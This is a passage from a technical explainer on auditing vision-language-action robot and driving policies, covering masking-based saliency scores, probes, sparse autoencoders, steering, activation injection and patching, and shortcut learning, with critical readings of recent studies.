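4. Run the policy again and compute the squared difference between the actions, $\delta_k = \lVert a_k - a^* \rVert^2$.
5. Repeat for $N$ masks, and give each location the average difference over the masks that hid it.

With $m_{k,i} = 1$ if mask $k$ keeps location $i$ and 0 if it hides it, the score is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1 - m_{k,i})\,\delta_k$$

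The denominator is the expected number of masks that hide the location. Zhang and colleagues used 100 masks and $p = 0.3$. They call $p$ the keep probability in their algorithm but the mask ratio in their table of settings, so it's unclear whether a typical mask hid 70% of the image or 30%. Anyone repeating the work would need to check the code.

Hiding several cells together helps with redundant cues, such as a school bus's lights and stop arm, because some random masks will hide both.

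The squared difference substitutes for a comparison of probability distributions. If the policy's actions follow a normal distribution with fixed spread $\sigma$, the usual measure of divergence between the original and masked distributions equals $\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the mean actions. The squared difference is a poor substitute when there are two good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, because a slight disturbance can switch the policy from one to the other and produce a very large difference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Since π0.5 generates each movement from random noise, an auditor should also start the original and masked runs from the same noise, or part of the difference will be due to chance.

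### A case with four patches

Suppose an image has four patches: a cup the robot must grasp, the gripper, the table and a poster on the wall. Hiding the cup moves the hand's target by 4 cm, hiding the poster moves it by 2 cm and hiding the gripper moves it by 1 cm, all in the same direction. Hiding the table doesn't move it. For simplicity, this example uses all six masks that hide exactly two patches.

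| Hidden patches | Change in target (cm) | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and poster | 6 | 36 |
| Cup and gripper | 5 | 25 |
| Cup and table | 4 | 16 |
| Poster and gripper | 3 | 9 |
| Poster and table | 2 | 4 |
| Gripper and table | 1 | 1 |

Three masks hide each patch. The cup scores $(36+25+16)/3 = 25.7$, the poster 16.3, the gripper 11.7 and the table 7.0. The ranking is right, and it shows that the policy depends on the poster. But the table scores 7.0 even though it has no effect, because the masks that hid it also hid other things. An auditor should therefore rely on the order of the scores rather than their size.

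The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) turns a map into one number. A *nuisance region* is a part of the image that should not affect the action, such as a wall or a shadow. If $H_k$ is the top-scoring $k$% of the image and $\Omega$ is the nuisance region, then

$$\mathrm{NMR}_k = \frac{|H_k \cap \Omega|}{|H_k|}$$

The poster is the only nuisance in the example. The ratio depends on the cutoff, because the top half of the image contains both the cup and the poster, which gives 50%, while the top quarter contains only the cup, which gives 0%.

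The exact definition also affects the result. In their main text, Zhang and colleagues select the locations that together hold the top $k$% of the total score, but in their appendix they select the highest-scoring pixels, which is the version used here. Another formula in the appendix divides the nuisance region's score by the score of the whole map. It gives 27% for the poster, but would still give 14% if the poster had no effect. An audit report should state which formula was used.

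### The cost of a real episode

In Zhang and colleagues' setup, the robot receives 20 commands a second and the policy runs once every eight commands, so a ten-second episode needs 25 model calls. Scoring the image at each of those calls takes 101 calls, one for the original image and 100 for the masks, which comes to 2,525 for the episode. At the reported 5.18 seconds per frame, scoring the whole episode takes a little over two minutes.

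With three cameras and 256 tokens per camera, hiding one image token at a time would take 768 masked calls per frame and would miss redundant cues. The random masks are a reasonable compromise, although they are still too slow to run while the robot moves. Running them on 5,000 ten-second episodes would take about a week on one such machine.

### Does the ratio track success?

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 3,600 recordings of 18 simulated tasks, then tested it on those tasks and 23 others. They ran each of the 41 tasks 25 times under each of five random seeds, for 5,125 attempts in all. The correlation between the nuisance ratio and the success rate was −0.77, so the model tended to fail more often on tasks where its actions depended more on the background. This correlation was calculated using the top 10% of the map. It was the strongest of the five cutoffs they tried, though they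 describe the others as only slightly weaker.

The correlation may be misleading because it combines familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The policy succeeded in 59% of attempts on tasks from its training and 24% on the others. If unfamiliar scenes also raise the nuisance ratio for some unrelated reason, pooling the two groups would create a correlation even if the ratio didn't predict which tasks fail within each group. The paper's text doesn't give separate correlations for the groups.

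Its table of results allows a partial check. Across the 41 tasks, the correlation between being a training task and the success rate is only about 0.49, because there are large exceptions. The policy never succeeded on three of the training tasks, but it succeeded 98% of the time at an unfamiliar one, taking a USB stick out of a computer. A ratio that merely separated the two groups could therefore reach only −0.49. Even in the case most favourable to the objection, the correlation left within the groups, taken together, would be at least

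$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77^2 - 0.49^2}{1 - 0.49^2}} \approx 0.68$$

in size. So pooling probably strengthened the result somewhat but can't account for most of it.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. A small object leaves more background in the frame, which raises the ratio even for a map that scores locations at random. Small objects may also be harder to grasp. An auditor could correct for the extra background by dividing the ratio by the nuisance region's share of the image. Failure can also cause a high ratio, since the camera on an arm that has strayed from its target records mostly background. Computing the scores on recorded successful demonstrations would avoid this problem.

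The study has 205 data points, but the five seeds give similar success rates on most tasks, so it is safer to count them as 41, one per task. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −0.61 to −0.87. The study also covers only one fine-tuned model. The ratio is a good way to decide which tasks to test more thoroughly, but the study doesn't provide a threshold below which a policy is safe.

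### Does the map match the policy?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ISS maps reflect what the policy does. In 1,000 episodes they altered the nuisance regions by changing their texture, warping them or covering them with blurred patches. They then compared how much the heat map changed with how much the action changed.

| Correlation between map change and action change | Texture | Warping | Patches |
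|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Attention | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Size of token vectors | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

ISS does best on every test, but the comparison favours it. Its maps are built from changes in the action, so we would expect them to vary with the action. The attention scores come from the last layer of the image encoder, before the model combines the image with the instruction. The attention map would therefore be the same whether the robot had to pick up the cup or the spoon, and randomising the action expert would not change it. The comparison does not show how ISS would perform against attention from the action expert itself.

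In another test, the researchers added random noise to nuisance regions and checked whether the maps were stable. ISS maps had a similarity of 0.995 to the originals, compared with 0.959 for attention maps and 0.999 for maps of token vector size. Stability is weak evidence for any of these methods, because a map that ignored the network entirely could be just as stable.

*Deletion* and *insertion* tests are more informative. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which applies them to a vision-language model, removes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the model's support for its original answer falls. It then adds the pixels to a blank image. For a robot, the auditor could delete the pixels in the top 10% of the map and compare the resulting change in action with the change from deleting a random 10%. The auditor could also fill the deleted pixels with a different replacement from the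 one used to produce the map.

### Blurred patches and single steps

Blurring an object is a poor substitute for removing it. A blurred red cup is still a red blob, so a policy that finds the cup by colour may hardly react, and the score will be too low. The blurred patch is also unlike anything in the training data, so the policy may react to the blur itself, and the score will be too high. Zhang and colleagues' data show some sign of this second problem. At their chosen settings, masking changed the action by an average squared difference of 0.0010 on training tasks and 0.0064 on unfamiliar ones. Either the policy depends on more of the image in unfamiliar scenes, or blur disrupts it more there.

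An auditor can check whether a result depends on the replacement by repeating the test with a different one. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) did this for whole inputs rather than image regions, replacing a camera's images, the robot's own state or the instruction during one phase of a task. The importance rankings from four types of replacement, including blur, grey and noise, correlated at 0.73 to 0.82 with one another. The order of importance was therefore fairly robust, but the sizes of the scores depended on the replacement. Realistically removing an object, which a later section covers, avoids much of this problem but takes more work.

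ISS also measures only the next action. A robot may correct a large deviation a moment later, or a small one may grow until the grasp fails. Kim and Park compared a ranking of inputs based on the immediate change in action with one based on rerunning the whole task. When they removed the top-ranked inputs, the immediate-change ranking scored 0.670 for the loss of success, the rerun ranking 0.810, and a random ranking 0.278. But with five phases and four inputs, the rerun method needs 2,688 complete simulated attempts per task. A sensible compromise is to use ISS to pick a few regions and then rerun the task with only those altered.

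The most important input also changed from one phase to the next in 25 of Kim and Park's 30 tasks, so a heat map of a single frame is a poor summary of an episode.

### Who decides what counts as nuisance?

In simulation, the software can label each pixel with the object it belongs to. On a real robot, the auditor needs a segmentation program to outline the objects, and its errors affect the ratio. If the program labels the edge of the cup as part of the wall, a policy that correctly uses the edge will look as if it depends on the wall.

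Someone has to judge which objects are nuisances, however accurately they are outlined. Zhang and colleagues count the robot, the objects of the task and supporting surfaces such as the table as relevant, and walls, reflections, shadows and distracting objects as nuisances. But the gripper's shadow can help show how far the hand is above the table, and a vase beside the cup is relevant if the arm might knock it over. Shi and colleagues found that masking the background reduced average success for every model they tested, which could mean that the policies had memorised the room or that they used fixed landmarks to judge position. Relying on landmarks might be acceptable for a robot bolted to a factory floor, but not for one that moves between homes.

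For a car, only what the previous section labels a distractor should count as nuisance. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, so a car that slows slightly for them should not get a worse score. The same goes for a shadow that emerges from behind a parked van before the person casting it does. Auditors should decide such cases in advance, as with the labels themselves, because it is tempting to reclassify a bright region as relevant after seeing it.

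## Reading internal signals and testing whether they drive the action

A masking test can show that a car's braking depends on the part of the image that contains a pedestrian, but not whether the car brakes for a person or for any tall dark shape. An auditor with access to the network's weights can read its activations to learn which facts about the scene it encodes. The auditor can then alter those activations and rerun the machine to test whether its movements depend on those facts. Reading and altering activations often give different results.

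### Training a probe

To train a probe, the auditor leaves the network unchanged and records its activations at one layer over many moments. The auditor then pairs each recording $h$ with the truth about the scene at that moment and fits a simple formula. For a yes-or-no fact it is usually

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the fact is true and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. A more powerful probe might work out the fact for itself from leftover image data, and its success would be weak evidence about the policy.

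Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained such probes on OpenVLA. They used ten tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, in which the robot picks up one of two black bowls and puts it on a plate. The simulator provided the correct labels for facts such as whether the bowl was on the plate or in the gripper. The researchers probed the language model's input and the output of each of its 32 layers. The probes were over 90% accurate at most of these points, and only those at the input did much worse. The researchers had expected early layers to encode objects better and late layers to encode actions better, but they found no such pattern.

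They attribute some of the high accuracy to how little the data varied. Apart from the two bowls, every object started in the same place in every task, and the destination was always the plate. A probe could therefore do well by learning how an attempt usually goes, for example that the bowl is in the gripper once the arm has risen. All the recorded attempts also succeeded, so the data included no examples of the case an auditor probably cares about most, in which the gripper closes but misses the bowl.

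Accuracy also needs a baseline. Lu and colleagues dropped facts that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but this rule would keep a fact that is true in 95% of frames, and a probe that always outputs "true" would be 95% accurate on it. An auditor should compare each probe with a constant guess and with a second probe that receives only the elapsed time and the arm's position. If the second probe does as well, the first probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network perceives the bowl. Probing a copy of the network with random weights also helps, since even an untrained network passes on some information from the image. The most convincing test puts the object in places that the probe's training data did not include.

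How the auditor splits the data into training and test sets also matters. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a probe can score well on a test frame because it was trained on the one before it. Lu and colleagues avoided this by putting each attempt entirely in one set.

Probes can also estimate quantities. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and a variant of π0 called π0-FAST. They report $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Predictions of the robot's hand position scored between 0.81 and 1.00, and predictions of the movement commands scored lower throughout.

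The hand position result is weaker evidence of perception in models that receive the robot's own position readings as input, because the probe may just be recovering those readings. OpenVLA received only one camera image and the instruction, so a good score for it is better evidence.

No probe can read a fact that is missing from the network's input. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines a "quantity of interest" as a function of the physical state $x$, but the network receives only an observation $o = h(x)$. If a full mug and an empty one look the same to the camera, their observations are identical. A probe that seems to tell them apart must be using something else, such as the mug's position if full mugs are usually placed on the left.

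### The boxes on a driving display

Some end-to-end driving systems can display boxes around other road users, or an occupancy map, which gives the probability that something is in each cell of the space around the car. A decoder that produces this display from the network's internal vectors works much like a probe. The main difference is that developers often train the decoder together with the network, which pushes the network to encode objects in a form the decoder can read. A correct box around a pedestrian is then good evidence that the network encodes the pedestrian. As the first section explained, it doesn't prove that the planner accounted for the pedestrian when choosing the path, especially if the planner also receives learned vectors, as Waymo's does.

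An auditor with access to the weights can test the link between box and path directly. The auditor can alter the shared vectors just enough to make the pedestrian's box disappear, then check whether the car still brakes. The auditor should also look for a small alteration that releases the brakes, then check whether the box is still there. If the box and the braking vary independently, the display is a poor guide to what the car will do.

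### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the facts that the auditor thought to ask about. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no such list. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few *features*, which are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers. Grant and colleagues use the form

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(W(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W^\top z + b$$

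The matrix $W$ turns the activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero, and the transpose of $W$ turns the result into an approximation $\hat h$ of the original vector. Training mainly minimises the squared error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$. In π0.5's action expert, $h$ has 1,024 numbers, so an SAE eight times as wide has 8,192 features, of which 64 are active at a time. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at when it is active.

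These names are of little use if $\hat h$ lacks information the policy needs. Grant and colleagues tested this by replacing $h$ with $\hat h$ while the simulated robot worked. π0.5's expert plans 50 moves at once and has one token for each. The robot succeeded in 81% of attempts with an SAE that reconstructed each token separately, compared with 90% when $h$ was not replaced. It succeeded in 3% with an SAE that first averaged the 50 tokens, even though that SAE's reconstruction score was above 0.95.

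The averaging explains how both numbers can be true. Suppose the first 25 tokens hold +1 for "reach" in one of the 1,024 positions, and the last 25 hold −1 for "withdraw". The average is 0. An SAE can reproduce this 0 perfectly and get an excellent score, but the software then writes 0 into all 50 tokens, which erases the plan to reach and withdraw. In π0.5, the differences between tokens distinguish approaching an object from handling it and finishing.

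Not every model depends on these differences. With averaging, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 80% to 7%, while that of SmolVLA, a small model with 450 million parameters, stayed at about 67%. The success rate of X-VLA, a model built to control different types of robot, rose from 51% to 80%.

Even without averaging, an accurate reconstruction can make a robot fail. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a middle layer of OpenVLA that captured 99.9% of the variation in the activations. When they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA picks its movements from fixed bins, so a tiny error can make it pick the wrong bin, which then affects the rest of the movement. The robot typically stopped, and it stayed stopped because the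 camera image no longer changed. π0.5, which produces continuous movements, kept at least 95% success at every layer they tried. An auditor should therefore check that the robot still works with the reconstruction in place before interpreting any feature.

### Switching features off

Each test of a feature takes many complete attempts, so Jin and colleagues needed a way to choose candidates. They looked for key moments in the path of the robot's hand, such as a change of direction, and grouped similar moments within each task. They then ranked features by how closely a spike or a step in their activity coincided with these moments. To switch a feature off, they set its strength to zero and changed the activations by only the resulting difference,

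$$h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z)$$

where Dec is the step that turns features back into activations and $z'$ is the edited list. This leaves intact whatever the SAE had failed to capture.

At OpenVLA's last layer, switching off one of the five top-ranked features reduced success from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while switching off randomly chosen features made no difference. In π0.5's vision-language part, switching off any single feature had little effect. In its action expert, switching off the top features of any ranking brought success close to zero at most layers, and switching off a feature chosen for its role in one task reduced success nearly as much in other tasks. The drop in success is therefore evidence that the robot needs the feature, but very little evidence that the feature represents a particular event.

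A test that shows no effect is just as hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues found that removing one feature had no effect in 54% of the combinations of concept and task they tried on π0.5, and in 92% on OpenVLA-OFT. The network may spread the same information over several features, so it could still be using a concept even when removing one feature changes nothing.

Success rates can also fail to reflect real changes in a robot's behavior. In each of two bowl-placing tasks, Jin and colleagues amplified a single feature by 50%. The robot lifted the bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task and 7.2 cm higher in the other, and it never failed. One of the two features came from the ranking and the other from the randomly sampled comparison group, which suggests that the ranking misses features that matter.

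### Steering

Amplifying a feature to get a particular behaviour is an example of *steering*. Häon and colleagues steer with individual neurons, which doesn't require an SAE. Part of each layer computes a sum $\sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$, where $f_i(x)$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed vector that the activity multiplies. They picked 10 or 20 neurons whose vectors favoured words related to "fast" and held their activity at a constant value. In simulation, OpenVLA then moved the robot's hand about 28% further, on average, than when they did the same with neurons related to "slow".

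Buurmeijer and colleagues steer with their probes instead. If a probe with weights $W$ predicts a value $\hat\xi$ above the permitted maximum, the smallest change that brings the prediction down to the limit is

$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the probe predicts that the robot will lift a bowl by 0.14 m, the limit is 0.10 m, and $W = (0.3, 0.4)$. Then $u = (-0.048, -0.064)$, and adding it to the activations lowers the prediction by exactly 0.04 m. The formula guarantees this change in the prediction but not a change in the robot's behavior, so the researchers tested the behavior separately on π0.5.

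| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | Reworded instruction | Neuron steering | Probe steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Holds a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Picks a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Picks a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

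These are strong results for controlling a robot. For an audit, they show that changing the activations in this direction can change which object the robot chooses, but not that the unmodified robot relies on this direction to choose.

Removing information is a better test of whether the policy uses it in normal operation. Grant and colleagues trained probes that predicted movement commands from activations with an $R^2$ of at least 0.97. When they removed the activations' components along the probes' directions, the policy failed, which is some evidence that it depends on those directions. An auditor should also remove the same number of random directions to check whether any removal of that size would break the policy.

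### Injecting one task's activations into another

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another to see what changes. Grant and colleagues extend it to whole attempts and call it *activation injection*. They record a robot's activations while it succeeds at task A. They then put the robot in front of scene B, give it the instruction for task B, and at every time step $t$ overwrite the activations at chosen layers $\ell$:

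$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

In π0.5, researchers overwrote the activations in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert for all 50 action tokens. They reasoned that if the activations represented a task, the robot would carry it out using the objects in front of it, but if they represented a path, the hand would follow the path from task A regardless of which objects were there.

To score the result, they compared each injected movement with the movements from the two original attempts. Let $\Delta_t$ be its similarity in direction to A's movement minus its similarity to B's. The *override rate* is

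$$\mathrm{OR} = \Pr\big[\Delta_t > \tau \;\big|\; |\Delta_t| > \tau\big], \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

The override rate leaves out ties, where the movement is about equally similar to A and B. If 60 of 100 steps are ties, 39 resemble A and one resembles B, the override rate is 97.5%, although fewer than half of the steps clearly followed A. Grant and colleagues therefore also report the rate with ties included, $\Pr[\Delta_t > 0]$.

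| Model | Injected attempts | Success at task B | Override, ties excluded | Override, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

GR00T N1.5 is an NVIDIA model for humanoid robots. The last column is only roughly comparable between rows, because the figures for X-VLA and GR00T come from the hand's velocity instead of the movement command, and SmolVLA's come from classifying whole attempts. Using the movement command for X-VLA gives 39.5%. These differences don't affect the π0.5 result, since only 0.3% of its steps were ties. Injecting a random vector of the same size into π0.5 gave an override rate of 45.5% in 200 attempts, about what chance would produce.

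SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two very different results, 78.6% from injecting into its action expert and 25.6% from injecting into its vision-language part. The first injection typically sent the hand to the wrong place, while the second left the robot stalled. Grant and colleagues suggest using this difference to diagnose failures, with a confident reach to the wrong place pointing to the action expert and a failure to commit to any movement pointing to the vision-language part. That is a reasonable first guess, but the evidence for it comes largely from faults the researchers created themselves.

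### The real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, using a π0.5 fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tasks, including putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking two blocks. When they gave the arm the instruction for the toy task but injected the activations for the block task, it went for the blocks in all 26 trials. When they swapped the two tasks, it carried out the toy task in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it first reached for the toy but failed to grasp it and then did something else. The arm never did the wrong task in 49 trials without injection, and did so once in 48 trials with random vectors.

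They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position. It closed its gripper on air, or on another block if one was there. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain the spilled soup.

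### Is the injected robot just playing back a recording?

Injecting at layers 16 and 17 is a weak test of that conclusion. These are the last two of the expert's 18 layers, so after the software overwrites them, little remains except converting the result into a movement, and the camera input can no longer have much effect.

The flow-matching arithmetic makes this clear. In the original attempt, the expert starts from random noise $\omega_A$ and takes ten steps that end at the movement $a_A$, so the steps add up to $a_A - \omega_A$. In the injected attempt, the expert takes the same steps from different noise $\omega_B$ and ends at

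$$\omega_B + (a_A - \omega_A) = a_A + (\omega_B - \omega_A)$$

If the noise is the same, the result is exactly $a_A$. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation and reused the original noise on the real arm to avoid the leftover term. The arm was therefore repeating the recorded movements, which took it to the recorded location. We would expect the 50 out of 50 even from a policy that normally tracks objects perfectly. When the researchers gave the arm the ordinary instruction without injection, it reached for the moved object.

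The random vectors rule out the possibility that any large disturbance would send the arm to the other task, but they don't settle this question, because a random vector isn't a recording of a movement. They do help answer the objection that the injected activations are unlike anything the policy normally produces. At layer 16, only 0.4% of injected activations fell within the range that covers 95% of natural ones. The random vectors were at least as far outside that range and didn't produce the other task, so being unusual can't by itself explain the override.

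Another experiment mixed recorded and live activations at two consecutive layers. When the recording made up a quarter of the mix at each layer, 4 of 35 attempts followed task A, compared with 34 when it made up half. If the second layer mostly passes on what it receives, the recorded share after both layers is about 44% in the first case and about three quarters ($1 - 0.5^2$) in the second. The results are then roughly what simple averaging would give, and need not mean that the recording has more influence than the live activations in an equal mix.

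The override rate is also a coarse measure. In one test, 87% of attempts still counted as following task A after the researchers shuffled the recorded steps into a random order. The rate evidently reflects the general direction of the movement more than the order of its steps.

The better evidence that movements are tied to coordinates comes from the unmodified policy, as in the basket example. In another task, π0.5 failed from 25 consecutive starting layouts but succeeded from 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. Success rates also drop sharply on benchmarks that move objects, such as LIBERO-PRO, as the next section discusses. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinates might be relative to the scene instead of the room. They suggest testing this by moving the entire simulated world, including the robot, but haven't done so.

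### Are instructions encoded, or used?

As the first section described, probes could identify the category of instruction with over 99% accuracy. This is an undemanding test, since the categories included an empty instruction and a negated one, which are easy to tell apart without understanding either. Whether the instruction affects the movement is more important.

The instruction matters a great deal when the scene leaves the goal open, according to data in the current version of Grant and colleagues' paper. In the LIBERO-Goal tasks, the robot faces the same scene each time and only the instruction identifies which of ten goals to pursue. With a blank instruction, π0.5's success on these tasks fell from 92.6% to 5.8%, while picking a goal at random would give about 10%. On a set of tasks where the layout differs, success fell only to 55.0%. These results don't support the claim that fine-tuned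 policies are "effectively vision-only", which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) attributes to an earlier version of the paper. The current version is more qualified.

A blank instruction is also an unusual input, so a drop in success may partly reflect its unfamiliarity rather than the missing information. On tasks where the scene gives strong clues, SmolVLA failed all 500 attempts with a blank instruction, although OpenVLA-OFT, as mentioned earlier, did well on the same tasks without one. On a different set of easy tasks, another version of SmolVLA succeeded almost as often without an instruction (82%) as with one (85%). The first version had probably become unable to function without a familiar sentence, whether or not it needed the information.

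π0.5 doesn't seem to use the words in the way a person would. When Grant and colleagues replaced the object's name and left the scene alone, the hand's final position didn't change significantly. Yet the whole sentence clearly selects among the ten goals. The likeliest explanation is that the policy treats the sentence as a label for a task it has practised.

A further experiment located where this label takes effect. Replacing the instruction with filler words of the same length reduced π0.5's success on LIBERO-Goal from 139 of 150 attempts to 12. When the researchers then set the activations of the instruction's tokens to their average under the true instruction, success returned to 137. Adding a single direction at layer 2 of the vision-language part produced 113 successes, compared with 6 for a random direction and 2 for another task's direction. These results are much better evidence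 than injection at the end of the action expert, because the policy still had to find the objects and plan the movement itself.

Edits at layers 2 and 5 worked, but a pilot study had found no effect at layers 9 and 13. Probe accuracy for the goal ranked the layers in nearly the opposite order, rising from 56.4% at the first layer to a peak of 76.4% at layer 13. An auditor who used probe accuracy to decide where to intervene would have picked layer 13, seen no effect, and might have concluded that the instructions don't influence the policy.

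Shi and colleagues provide a likely reason. When they blocked π0.5's action expert from using the text while it generated movements, success on LIBERO-Goal stayed at about 96%. When they stopped the image and text tokens from exchanging information beforehand, success fell to 11.5%. The image tokens apparently take in the instruction early on, and the action expert then gets it from them. The first result alone would have suggested that language is irrelevant.

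In the same study, stopping the exchange between image and text reduced success on LIBERO's long tasks from 93.5% to zero. Also blocking the action expert's access to the text raised success to 71.5%, so text tokens that had never combined with the image were apparently worse for the robot than no text at all. Some of the damage from blocking a pathway can therefore come from the unusual state it creates rather than from the missing information.

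Wulff and Cangelosi examine finer changes in wording. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and altered the instruction by using synonyms, vaguer words, reversed directions ("left" for "right"), objects absent from the scene, or no text. They then patched the activations from the original instruction into the altered run, one layer at a time, and measured

$$\mathrm{AcP}(\ell) = M(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}) - M(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}})$$

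where $M$ is the error in the predicted movement. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 both reacted strongly to missing text and reversed directions, but comparatively little to vaguer words or absent objects. The errors are relative to the original demonstration, so a robot that correctly obeyed "right" would also score badly. The results show that the wording influences the movement, but not that the influence is correct. The study didn't run the robots either, so it can't tell us whether any of these changes would make a task fail.

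To save time, auditors might estimate these effects from gradients, a shortcut called *attribution patching*. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the error:

$$\mathrm{AcP}(\ell) \approx (a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}})^\top \nabla_{a_\ell} M$$

The estimates correlated with real patching at 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but at 0.09 for π0.5, where the estimates for reversed directions had the wrong sign in some layers. An auditor should check the estimates against real patching on each new model before relying on them.

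### Patching between scenes that differ in one fact

Wulff and Cangelosi suggest extending their method to images. This would be more informative for auditing perception than injecting a different task, because the two runs would differ in only one fact and the patched activations would stay closer to normal.

Suppose an auditor has two copies of a street scene, one with a pedestrian stepping into the road and one without. An Alpamayo model brakes at 4 m/s² in the first and doesn't brake in the second. The auditor runs the empty scene again, but at one layer copies in the activations of the half-dozen tokens that cover the pedestrian. The share of the braking that this restores is

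$$r = \frac{b_{\text{patched}} - b_{\text{without}}}{b_{\text{with}} - b_{\text{without}}}$$

If the car now brakes at 3 m/s², $r$ is 75%. Most of the braking in this scene then depends on the information in those few tokens at that layer.

The result also depends on which layer is patched. Patching these tokens at the input is almost the same as pasting the pedestrian into the picture, so $r$ will be high whatever the later layers do. Patching the action expert's last layer just reproduces the braking. The middle layers of the vision-language part are the most informative, because the auditor can compare what a probe reads there with what the patch restores. If a probe finds the pedestrian but the patch restores no braking, the information may already have moved to other tokens, so the auditor should patch more tokens before concluding that the car ignores the information. As a control,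 copying the same number of tokens from an unchanged stretch of road should restore almost no braking.

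## Testing for shortcuts by changing the scene

The two street scenes in the patching test differ only in the pedestrian. An auditor who can't inspect the network's internals can still use such a pair by running the machine on both scenes and comparing what it does. These comparisons are especially good at finding a *shortcut*, a cue that predicted the right action in training but isn't the reason the action was right.

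Let $u$ stand for the facts that should determine the action, such as a cup's position and the task in the instruction. Let $v$ stand for everything else, such as the camera angle and the colour of the wall. A policy without shortcuts chooses its action $a$ so that

$$P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u)$$

Once $u$ is fixed, changing $v$ doesn't change the action. But the equation isn't a sufficient test, because a robot that makes the same movement in every scene also satisfies it. An auditor therefore has to change $v$ and check that the action stays the same, then change $u$ and check that the action changes in the right way.

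De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the classic example of a shortcut. A network learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking starts. A network trained with the dashboard covered drives better, even though it has less information.

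### How training data creates shortcuts

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trace many shortcuts to how researchers assemble robot data. They studied 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings from many projects. Each project has its own rooms, cameras and tasks, so a policy can infer the task from the scene's appearance. In simulation, they told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three reached for a can of Coke instead, which is a task found only in a different part of the data.

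To measure variety within one part, they converted the first image of each recording into a vector and computed

$$S = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\lVert p-q \rVert^2}\right]}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the vectors of two randomly chosen images and $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and rises as they spread out. For the gap between parts, they applied the same formula to images from different parts. The robot data was far less varied within each part than ordinary image collections, and the parts barely overlapped.

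A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a dataset has two equally large parts that share no tasks and no viewpoints. The normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other, is then

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within each part, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per part, $C = 0$ and the result is 1. With four of each, all equally common, $C = 8$ and the result is one third.

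That fall is less reassuring than it looks, because only the total in the denominator has grown. In both cases the viewpoint reveals which part a recording came from, so viewpoint and task still share exactly one bit of information. Removing the clue requires the parts to overlap, and Xing and colleagues give a second formula in which the upper limit on $\bar I$ falls to zero as the parts come to share all their values. But if both parts contain the same tasks and viewpoints in very different proportions, the viewpoint is still a clue to the task, even though the formula gives zero. An auditor reviewing training data should therefore count how often each task appears with each viewpoint.

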